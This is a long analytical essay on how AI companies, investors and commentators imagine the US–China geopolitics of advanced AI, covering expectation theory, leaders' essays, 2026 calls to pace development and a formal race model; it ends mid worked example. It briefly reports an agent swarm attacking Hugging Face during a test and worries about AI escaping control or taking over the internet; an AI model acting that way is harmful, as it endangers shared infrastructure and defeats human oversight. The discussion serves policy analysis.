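# How AI developers and technologists imagine the geopolitics of advanced AI

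## The people, the basic ideas and the theory of technological expectations

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), their investors and the writers who cover the technology make many predictions about world politics. Some expect a contest between the United States and China that one side has to win. Others expect governments to take over the leading laboratories, sign a treaty, or do very little while the technology spreads and the balance of power stays roughly the same. A shared picture of how advanced AI will change relations between states is an *imagined geopolitical future*. It may be accurate, but it may also change what companies and governments do even if it is wrong. Sociologists have studied that effect since the 1990s in fields such as biotechnology and industrial filtration.

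### The technology communities

The *technology communities* are the overlapping groups who build, fund and comment on advanced AI: company leaders, technical staff, investors, and the writers and campaigners around them. They disagree about many things.

The safety-minded camp fears that AI systems could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe, and it wants development to be slower or more closely supervised. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, responded in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that the work should stop altogether. Accelerationists hold nearly the opposite view. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of the same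 year that any slowing of its development will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that such deaths are "a form of murder".

Defence-oriented technologists at companies such as Palantir and Anduril, which sell software and weapons to Western armed forces, see AI mainly as an instrument of state power. Open-source advocates want developers to publish their models so that anyone can run and alter them, and object to any small group, public or private, keeping the technology to itself. Ben Goertzel, who helped to coin the phrase "artificial general intelligence", holds similar views. He distrusts both central government and corporate monopoly, and favours decentralised control built on blockchains.

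People who hold these positions respond differently to the same foreign rival. Accelerationists see it as a reason to hurry, and defence contractors see it as a reason for companies to work more closely with the military. Some safety-minded people want an agreement with the rival, while others conclude that a careful developer should build advanced AI first. Advocates of open models tend to see secrecy as a mistake, because a country whose models everyone uses gains influence that a closed laboratory gives up.

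Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), a critic of the whole scene, groups most of its leading figures under *cyberlibertarianism*, the belief that technology brings freedom by itself and that democratic governments mainly get in its way. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* treats *longtermism*, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, as one strand of it. The label partly fits Andreessen but fits others badly. It also covers Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher who warns of human extinction, as well as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, although the paper also observes that Yudkowsky and Bostrom favour centralised approaches to AI safety. This grouping is too coarse for a study of geopolitics, because people who disagree about whether a central authority should control AI will also disagree about what states are going to do with it.

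### What the main terms mean

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary widely. Belsunces Gonçalves collects some based on learning without supervision, some on outperforming people economically, and a few on consciousness. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it financially, as AI that generates at least $100 billion in profits. A company could meet one of these definitions years before it meets another, or meet only one of them. The developers said to be racing to AGI have therefore not agreed on what would count as reaching it.

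*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing much of the work of designing their successors, which may speed up progress. It matters to geopolitics because it could turn a small lead into a large one. If one developer is six months ahead of another and both advance at the same steady pace, the gap stays at six months of work. But if a developer's own systems make its research ten times faster once it passes some threshold, the leader completes five years' worth of work in the six months before its rival reaches the same threshold. This assumes that the rival cannot copy or steal the results, and that research does not stall for lack of chips, electricity or time to run experiments, all of which can be disputed.

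A *decisive strategic advantage*, a term Bostrom popularised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, possibly permanently. People often conflate this with recursive self-improvement, which is one proposed route to such a lead but would not necessarily produce it. For example, five years of extra research may be very valuable and still not neutralise a rival's nuclear-armed submarines.

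*Export controls* are government limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making equipment or AI models abroad. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

These terms can be used to break an imagined geopolitical future into three questions: who competes, what governments do, and what the leader gains. In the *race narrative*, two states compete, usually the United States and China, and one of them must win. In the most dramatic version, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. A *diffusion race* has the same two competitors, but the winner is the country whose chips, models and standards are most widely used, regardless of who reaches AGI first. Because the two narratives differ on what the leader gains, they support opposite policies on chip exports. A government that wants to reach AGI before its rival has reason to deny that rival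 chips, while a government that wants the world to use its technology has reason to sell them. In other accounts, the competitors are companies, and states are their customers or regulators. Speakers often answer only one of the three questions explicitly and leave the audience to infer the rest.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

The *sociology of expectations* is the study of how statements about a technology's future attract money, allies and rules in the present. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) describe a shift from looking into the future to looking at it. Sociologists taking this approach set aside whether a forecast will come true and ask what people are using it to do. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, studied these questions in fields including stem cells and nanotechnology. An editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues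 (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, became a standard reference.

One of that editorial's co-authors, the Dutch innovation scholar Harro van Lente, had supplied the central mechanism. After spending time among people developing membranes for filtering liquids and gases, he came to think that their work began with a promise, whereas engineering is usually described as starting with a problem that engineers then solve. *Forceful Futures* (Van Lente, 2000) traced the path "from promise to requirement", a cycle that runs roughly as follows.

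1. Someone makes a broad promise on behalf of a technology, vague enough for people with different interests to sign up to it.
2. Funders, firms and officials put the promise on their agendas. For a time it shelters the work from demands for results.
3. The same people turn the promise into particular requirements, such as a performance target, a budget or a date. What was an option has become something that somebody has to deliver, and a firm that stays out must now explain why.
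4. They compare progress with the requirements, then strengthen, qualify or drop the promise, and the cycle begins again.

Brown and Michael report van Lente's explanation of why people may feel bound by a technological promise they did not make. He argues that the promise works like a tacit contract, which can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". The only way to test a claim about a machine that does not yet exist is to try to build it, so even a doubter has some reason to pay for the attempt.

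Competition strengthens these expectations considerably. At membrane conferences, engineers wanted to know what Shell was planning and what Japan's national programmes contained, and they talked about the need to avoid being left behind. Each firm that joined made the field look more credible to the others. One interviewee even took van Lente's own research as a sign, reasoning that if a university was studying the history of membranes, there must be something in them. Academic research on AI races might have a similar effect. Van Lente also studied the international race to develop high-definition television, which shows that governments and firms were running technology races long before anyone proposed one for AGI.

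Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on an observation by Alfred Nordmann and Arie Rip about statements of the form "if this technology arrives, then we must prepare for that". The "if" clause is speculative, but the "then" clause uses it as the basis for an urgent task, and the discussion moves on to how to carry out that task.

A statement is *performative* when making it helps bring about what it describes. Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts (2026), in *Interrogating the imaginary turn*, a review of research on technology and war, give the example of calling a weapon "disruptive", which may lead armed forces to change their practice more than the weapon's technical abilities would justify. A claim about AI can be performative only in part, because a belief about who is competing can fulfil itself much more easily than a belief about what leadership is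 worth. If enough officials in Washington and Beijing believe that they are in a race and spend accordingly, then they are in a race, but their spending does not make it true that the winner will dominate the world.

Performative effects do not always run in the direction the speaker intends. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied how financial traders use economic models, allowed that using a model can make the world less like it. A vivid enough warning about an AI arms race might similarly push two governments into a treaty. Many promises also fail. Brown and Michael insist on distinguishing how people represent a future from what then happens, and they point out that those involved are well aware the two can differ, since anyone in a technical field can list predicted futures that never arrived.

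### Who is confident, and about what

If promises attract money, it matters whether the people making them believe them. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, MacKenzie proposed a pattern called the *certainty trough*. Brown and Michael draw it as a curve, plotting a person's uncertainty against their distance from the place where the knowledge is produced. Uncertainty is high among those who do the experiments, because they have seen how untidy the results are. It is lower among users, who receive the finished claim without seeing those results. It rises again among outsiders and competitors, who may back another technology or object on moral, economic or political grounds.

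The simplest prediction for AI is that researchers who train and test models should be less sure of the grand claims than the investors, officials and commentators who rely on them, and that committed opponents should also be doubtful. But Brown and Michael found that scientists who were hesitant about their results as researchers made strong claims as entrepreneurs. They suggest that such a person has two roles, and that the entrepreneur is a user of the researcher's knowledge, using it to attract investment. The head of an AI company has both roles, so a chief executive's confident essay does not refute the certainty trough, and it is poor evidence of what the company's technical staff think.

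Brown and Michael developed this idea from a study of xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They combined documents going back two decades or more with interviews of researchers, surgeons and policy staff and with focus groups of the public. They call their evidence a small snapshot, but it does show change over time, which a single survey would miss. As disappointments accumulated, fewer people remained in the confident middle, and the trough narrowed. Those nearest to the laboratory generalised from the disappointments and became wary of stem cells as well. People further away were more inclined to see xenotransplantation as the old technology that had failed and stem cells as the new one that would work.

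Some supporting evidence comes from the AI field. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists based in the United Kingdom between 2017 and 2019. Many complained that hype led the public to expect or fear more than they could deliver, and many also admitted to exaggerating slightly to win funds. Those who exaggerated were acting as both researchers and entrepreneurs, which is consistent with the proviso. The interviews predate the large language models that brought AGI into everyday politics, and they deal more with research funding than with relations between states.

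The trough also depends on which subject a person is close to. An engineer at a leading AI laboratory is close to the training of models. But judging whether a lead in AI would let one country coerce another requires knowledge of deterrence, military logistics and the behaviour of governments, and the engineer has about as little direct contact with these as a venture capitalist has with the laboratory. The theory would therefore predict that builders are cautious about the technology and possibly overconfident about the geopolitics. Diplomats and officers might show the opposite combination. A survey that asks people only how confident they are about "AI's impact on world politics" would mix the two kinds of confidence and produce no clear result.

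A study of builders' expectations therefore has to record the occasion on which they spoke as well as what they said. It can use the media scholar Andreas Hepp's distinction between large firms' "loud" talk about the future and the "quiet" talk of the groups around them.

### From a small group's vision to a national one

The sociology of expectations is well suited to studying projects and fields, but to study how a vision of the future becomes part of a state's policy, scholars have turned to the concept of a *sociotechnical imaginary*. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced it in 2009 in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. As Biegon and colleagues recount, the first definition covered shared ideas of social life and order that a country's scientific and technological projects reflect. Jasanoff widened it in 2015 to "collectively held, institutionally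 stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people see as attainable through science and technology.

The revision let scholars look for imaginaries in companies and international bodies as well as in states. Readers sometimes miss that it also excluded visions no institution has adopted, however many people have read them. Jasanoff and Kim had tied the concept to observable uses of state power: which priorities a government selects, where it puts its money, what infrastructure it builds, and whose dissent it accepts or suppresses.

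Stephen Hilgartner, writing about synthetic biology, used the term *vanguard visions* for futures that small groups promote before the wider society shares them. Much of what AI companies and their circles write about geopolitics fits this description, at least at first. Some vanguard visions spread until officials repeat them as common sense, and others stay with the people who thought of them. An idea found in a founder's essay is a vanguard vision, and to call it a sociotechnical imaginary, a researcher would have to show that it has also shaped a budget, a procurement rule or the organisation of a ministry.

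The word "desirable" in Jasanoff's definition fits the AI race awkwardly, because much of the race narrative concerns a future that its tellers dread, in which the other side wins. An older tradition in the study of international relations is better suited to describing such fears. In a 1999 study of the Cuban missile crisis, Jutta Weldes used the term *security imaginary* for the established meanings that officials draw on to understand who "we" are, who threatens us and how to respond. The race narrative draws on both traditions, combining a hope about what technology will do with an inherited idea of who the enemy is.

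### A worked example

The sentence "whoever reaches AGI first will dominate" contains at least four claims: that AGI is a definite event which someone can reach first; that the first to reach it will be ahead by a meaningful margin; that the margin will last, because recursive self-improvement or something like it keeps followers from catching up; and that the lead converts into power over other states despite their weapons, alliances and spies. If a listener gives each claim a probability of, say, 0.7, assuming the ones before it hold, the probability that all four are true is about 0.24. A listener who hears the sentence as a single plausible claim is likely to give it a much higher probability.

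The sentence fully answers only one of the three geopolitical questions, which is what leadership is worth. "Whoever" doesn't name the competitors, and American audiences tend to assume the rival is China. The sentence is so useful as an opening promise because it doesn't mention governments, so people who want quite different things from the state can all repeat it.

The requirements come next. If being first is everything, then whatever limits speed becomes a matter of national security. Developers say they need computing power, so the first requirement is to secure chips at home and keep them from the rival through export controls. Chips need data centres and power stations, and these need more money than ordinary returns might justify, which gives companies a reason to seek public guarantees and investors a reason to accept losses. Rules also limit speed, so a three-month safety review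 is now seen as giving the rival three months. Meanwhile the rival government sees the building programme and starts its own, and the first side points to this as proof that the race is real. Commentators then use milestones, such as a newly released model or a count of chips, to judge who is ahead. By this stage, people take it for granted that being first is everything.

The demand for lighter rules also depends on the usually unstated premise that regulation slows the home side more than it protects it. Someone who fully believes the original sentence could draw other conclusions. If the first AGI confers domination, a carelessly built one is a disaster for its owner as well, so strict supervision of the leading laboratories looks prudent. Nationalisation, sabotage of the rival's programme, or a treaty that forbids anyone to go first might too. When a speaker moves from the sentence straight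 to deregulation, the speaker's other interests are part of the reason.

This account describes how influence could work. Showing that it did in a given case is harder, and the evidence differs from one demand to the next.

| Demand | What would show that the sentence contributed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Officials' working papers give first arrival at AGI as a reason for a limit, and the limit follows the needs of AGI developers | The limit came before officials met the claim, or follows older military worries such as weapons design |
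| Money | Funders raise their commitments after accepting the claim and cite a rival's spending when they do | Spending follows customers' demand and would have made sense without any prospect of AGI |
| Lighter rules | Legislators take up the race argument and then drop or weaken particular provisions | The same companies sought the same exemptions earlier on grounds of cost, or the rules pass regardless |

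Timing is the easiest test of whether a claim influenced policy. The American chip restrictions of October 2022 came before the release of ChatGPT that November, so the surge of AGI talk after ChatGPT cannot have caused them, though earlier talk might have. Timing alone never proves influence, since companies have long cited the race with China in their lobbying and legislators had their own worries about China. Comparing countries provides stronger evidence. If officials in two countries heard the same claim from the same people and only one government acted, something besides the claim must partly explain the difference. Private records are better evidence than speeches, because a minister who has already decided on a policy for the sake of jobs may cite the race as the most respectable public reason. In that case the claim helped to justify the policy without helping to cause it. It may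 still have made the policy easier to pass, a smaller effect that is worth measuring separately.

### An account of AGI as "deep hype"

Belsunces Gonçalves makes the fullest attempt in this literature to tell such a story about AGI. Ordinary hype centres on a product, creates a sense that time to act is running out, and collapses when the product disappoints. *Deep hype*, in this account, is the promise that civilisation will be transformed at an unspecified date. Nobody can check that promise in the present, so it never quite disappoints. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype. Four concern AGI itself (what it is, what it is for, when it will arrive and what it is worth), and five concern its consequences, one of which is geopolitical.

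The short passage on geopolitics describes how military and policy circles, including the RAND Corporation, an American think tank with close ties to defence, compare AGI to nuclear technology and warn of an "AGI arms race" between the United States and China. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that these narratives turn AGI developers into strategic assets, justify aggressive investment, and enable regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. The main example is Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project backed by technology companies and endorsed by President Trump, which its supporters justify by the need to stay competitive.

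This resembles the promise-requirement cycle, and Stargate is a large, physical project, but the argument rests on selected statements by prominent people. Belsunces Gonçalves does not trace any rule from a company's proposal to a government's decision, or ask whether customer demand for AI services would have been enough for investors to fund the data centres. The paper also gets one sequence of events wrong, which matters because order is a substantial part of the evidence in an argument about what statements led to. It places the Future of Life Institute's letter six days after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the US Senate, but by its own dates, 22 March and 16 May 2023, the letter came nearly eight weeks earlier.

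The claim that AGI promises escape checking is only partly right. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and Demis Hassabis, its head, said in 2025 that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. Both named dates that people can hold them to. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fits the claim better, since he said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, which researchers disputed in 2025 and which has become harder to maintain as the systems have improved. The more useful parts of the argument do not need this assumption, because a promise can draw in money and weaken oversight whether or not the technology eventually works.

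### Three traditions and a shortage of method

The weaknesses in that paper are common in the field. Biegon and colleagues surveyed how scholars of international relations and security use the word "imaginary" and concluded that its use has spread faster than efforts to define it. They identify three traditions. Work on social imaginaries, from philosophers such as Cornelius Castoriadis and Charles Taylor, concerns the background understandings that let ordinary people live together. Work on sociotechnical imaginaries concerns futures reached through science and technology, and work on security imaginaries concerns how a community pictures its identity and its enemies. Some scholars use several kinds of imaginary in one article without explaining how they fit together, and others attach the word to an established concept without adding much to it.

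Biegon and colleagues also complain that researchers in the field have largely neglected method. Most of these researchers interpret texts, mainly official speeches, strategies and reports, and mostly from North America and Europe. Interviews and ethnography are rarer, and a close description of a few people's daily conversation may not show whether anyone else shares their outlook. The criticism is more telling because Biegon and colleagues are sympathetic to the field. They edited the journal issue that their article introduces, regard the three traditions as complementary, and want the research to flourish.

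According to the same review, researchers in this field tend to ask how a policy became thinkable and avoid testing hypotheses about causes. This is a deeper reason why the literature has trouble showing influence on policy. The question is legitimate and useful for studying the AI race, since officials cannot pursue an AGI strategy until they see AGI as something states might have strategies about. But answering it does not establish that the idea changed a budget. Showing that requires the dated documents, comparisons and rival explanations that political scientists and historians use, as well as a careful reading of what people said.

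To study imagined geopolitical futures carefully, researchers therefore have to state which of the three traditions they are using and what they would accept as a finding. They have to show that a group shares an imagined future, which a single essay by a chief executive cannot establish, and record who was speaking, to whom, and what the speakers stood to gain. If they make a claim about policy, they must trace that future's influence on decisions that required someone to give something up, and look just as hard for cases in which officials heard the promise and did nothing. Biegon and colleagues would also include the visions that lost out and those of people outside Europe and North America, which researchers have seldom collected.

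## What industry leaders write about why AI leadership matters

Much of the public argument for leading in AI comes from a few essays by people with a stake in the result. Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until 2024 and then started an investment fund. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei runs its competitor Anthropic. All four have written that the United States should stay ahead of China, but they give different reasons. By September 2026, Altman and Amodei were also calling for AI development to slow down.

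### Four cases for staying ahead

In "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), Andreessen dismisses the fear that AI will decide to kill people as a category error. His argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap to superintelligence. He worries that China's leaders will use AI to control their own population and then spread that use abroad. He wants American companies, scientists and governments to make Western AI dominant everywhere, eventually including China. He describes a diffusion race, because he measures victory by whose AI the world uses.

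*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects the main geopolitical claims in Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (June 2024). Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2027. If AI systems then took over AI research, a lead of "mere months" could separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones, and within years older armed forces would be "hopelessly outclassed". He expected superhuman hacking, billions of drones and missile defences strong enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. He thought the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the benefits if China accepted limits on the spread of superintelligence.

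Altman wrote in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that the world had to choose between AI led by democracies and AI led by authoritarian governments. He called for better security at the laboratories, many more data centres and power plants, clearer export rules and new international norms. A year earlier, he and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had proposed an international agency to oversee superintelligence. In the 2024 article, he still supported international rules but wanted a coalition led by the United States to write them.

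Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use the resulting military superiority to pressure rivals, and offer them access to AI's benefits, until they preferred joining it to competing with it. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

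The same objection would not defeat all of these arguments. Someone who doubts that AI could ever defeat a nuclear deterrent has reason to reject Aschenbrenner's case, but not Andreessen's.

### What changed in 2026

Amodei's position is the easiest to follow because he published four long pieces in eleven months. In January 2026, he still thought a slowdown was hopeless. He argued in "The Adolescence of Technology" that authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies stopped, and wrote, "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop." Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes him describing China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. He listed AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one. He also complained that some people who had warned about AI in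 2023 and 2024 sounded religious and called for extreme measures without evidence. Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that most of them had been very restrained. By June, Amodei was writing that governments were at least a year behind the technology.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slowing improvements in AI capabilities for two reasons. First, AI systems were now doing enough AI research to speed up progress across the industry, which he identified as the start of recursive self-improvement. Second, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He still thought that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about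 the dangers from the weaker models of that time. With current models, he believed, even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

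*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reading of the letter, explains that the plan lets democracies slow down only by as much time as they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei feared that if they slowed down any further, China would move ahead, which he wrote "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment and to crack down on smuggling. These restrictions would support the slowdown, since a bigger lead gives democracies more time to go slowly.

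Amodei therefore changed his mind about speed but not about China. Evidence about AI systems, which he sees every day, changed his view of speed. He has no such access when it comes to what a Chinese lead would mean, and his opinion on that stayed the same. The certainty trough would predict this, although one chief executive is weak evidence for it. His new position is also closer to Aschenbrenner's old one than it looks. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the United States could "cash in" some of it on safety work when AI began to improve itself. Amodei believes that this has begun, so it is time to start using the lead for safety work.

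Altman moved in the same direction. He told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" on the day that AI company employees published an open letter on the subject (Fist and Khan, *Should we pace AI self improvement*). In September he agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI had been discussing the matter for weeks (Gupta 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). He also promised to accept similar outside oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause but still founded xAI the same year. His comment does not show whether he accepts the limit tied to China or the request about chips.

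Andreessen's October 2023 manifesto was, if anything, more hostile to slowing down than his essay four months earlier. President Trump also sided against slowing down when reporters asked him about Amodei's letter, saying that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins".

Amodei's plan needs China's cooperation at its last step, and the first signs from Beijing were discouraging. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the state-backed *Global Times* called the letter a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argues that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which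 hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. Leaders may react differently from the public.

Others objected that the call for everyone to slow down came from Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its head made the request. A general slowdown would help preserve Anthropic's lead, but it could also make the company less attractive to investors who hope for rapid growth, so the commercial motive is hard to judge. Anthropic's commitments are more informative, because in September it bound itself only to admitting evaluators and made limits on the rate of progress conditional on an agreement with its competitors.

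Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 30 November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still opposed a pause, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), whose AI Futures Project published the scenario AI 2027, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower work, far longer than the American lead. He wants a pause in AI research to begin as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. He agrees with Amodei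 that China must not win, and they disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs.

### The argument for racing, premise by premise

In its strongest form, the case for racing has five premises. None of the four writers sets them out as a list, and Andreessen's argument does not need all five.

1. AGI is near.
2. Once AI reaches that level, progress will be sudden.
3. The first country to hold it gains lasting power.
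4. The rival is racing to get it.
5. The rival's victory would be worse than the risks of haste.

The conclusion of this argument is that the United States should hurry, even if that means somewhat less safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude the opposite. They warn that a country that races may lose the race, start a war, or lose control of what it builds. They rely on existing research rather than new data, but they address all of the argument's premises.

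**AGI is near.** A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts put the chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 per cent, and that is twenty years after Aschenbrenner's date. This objection has weakened considerably. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of the time to AGI have fallen quickly, that many people now expect it within a decade, and that a few think it is already here. The kind of self-improvement that Amodei reported in September also makes the later dates harder to defend. The definition of AGI remains a difficulty, because AI that can do research may arrive well before AI that can run the shipyards a navy needs.

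Part of the case for racing is that progress will be sudden. More than half of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect a century's worth of progress in a decade, unless countries agree to slow down. These are forecasts, and sceptics such as the political scientist James Fearon reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. AI researchers have no special knowledge of procurement. And fast progress supports racing only if the leader pulls away. If AI systems are speeding up research throughout the industry, as Amodei says, the followers speed up too, and they may stay only a few months behind.

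**Some argue that whoever has advanced AI first will gain lasting power.** *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats this claim separately from other arguments for racing and notes that advocates rarely use the term "decisive strategic advantage", even when their argument depends on it. Amodei, for example, writes of a "durable advantage". Many people expect that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines or build a perfect missile shield. Fearon argues that the enemy could respond with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others expect spies to copy any advance. Bauschard adds that drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, and that a country can lead in some of these while trailing in others.

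Rendall and colleagues answer that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against complacency, but an argument from ignorance cannot support a confident prediction that the winner will dominate. The analogy also undermines the case for racing, because nobody can count on controlling a machine so far beyond human understanding. Bauschard finds this problem in Amodei's letter, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but, when he turns to China, assumes that it will obey the state that owns it.

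The belief that advanced AI could give one country permanent dominance can do harm even if it is false, because a government that expects its rival to gain that dominance may act first. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war is unlikely for now because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would grow if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves, and they are especially concerned about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

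In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen "if and when" China's Communist Party mobilised for AGI, so he saw the race as partly still to come. Rendall and colleagues see little sign in public that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the race story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also note that Washington has relaxed its chip controls several times, which is odd for a government in a race it must win.

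A defender can reply that the most important programmes would be secret, or that China could start racing later. Both are possible, but the premise is then only that China might race, and what the United States does next can affect whether it does.

**Advocates of racing argue that a rival's victory would be worse than the risks of haste.** Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials will accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because they think falling behind would be even worse. One objection is that human extinction would be a disaster for both countries, while people who survived a Chinese victory could still change things later. Advocates respond that superintelligence might let a dictatorship last forever. Amodei adds that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are working to avoid, so China's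 victory could bring both disasters.

This response assumes that the American winner would be careful and remain democratic. Rendall and colleagues reply that a monopoly could also serve an American dictator, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people want. They also write that it would be foolish to ignore an existential danger from AI merely because it is improbable, but the same reasoning applies to permanent dictatorship and so also supports the other side. Whether the premise holds depends on how likely each disaster is and how much haste changes the odds, which a vivid description of one disaster cannot settle.

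Ordinary safety rules may not force this choice. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would set the United States back by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent, while the country has a tenfold advantage in computing power. That may be a good answer to companies that cite China when they object to safety tests. The estimate does not cover a slowdown like Amodei's, which is meant to use up months of the lead.

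### A model of the race

In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how competition affects caution. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, every team gets nothing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and another team's at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and at *e* = 1, it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

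Suppose that there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore gives up if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which means that *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing, so it chooses exactly that level, up to a maximum of 1:

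*s* = Δ/*e*

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity reduces that chance to 60 per cent.

In this model, Aschenbrenner and Amodei are therefore right that a larger lead allows more caution. But reducing enmity between the rivals does so just as well, and some measures affect both. Denying chips to a rival may increase the lead by half and also increase the rival's enmity by half, in which case the leader can be no more cautious than before. The policy adviser is, in effect, objecting that Amodei's language increases enmity, which the model calls *e*.

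The model also shows, surprisingly, that teams become more reckless as they learn more about each other's capabilities. If two completely hostile teams have capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety level averages only about 0.33, because close races are common and lower the average. This is a reason to worry about constant public comparisons of American and Chinese capabilities. The result doesn't count against Amodei's evaluators, because they would mainly check what a company is doing about safety, and the model doesn't cover such checks.

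Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that the first powerful AI decides everything, so their model cannot be evidence that it would. The teams in the model also choose only once. They cannot sign an agreement, inspect each other or build trust, all of which Amodei's last step and Lifland's negotiations would require.

### A worked example

A government doesn't yet know what its rival is doing when it has to decide whether to hurry. The numbers below are illustrative. A safe American victory has a value of 1, a safe Chinese victory 0.4, and a disaster 0. An unhurried American project has a 5 per cent chance of disaster, and hurrying raises either country's chance by 15 percentage points.

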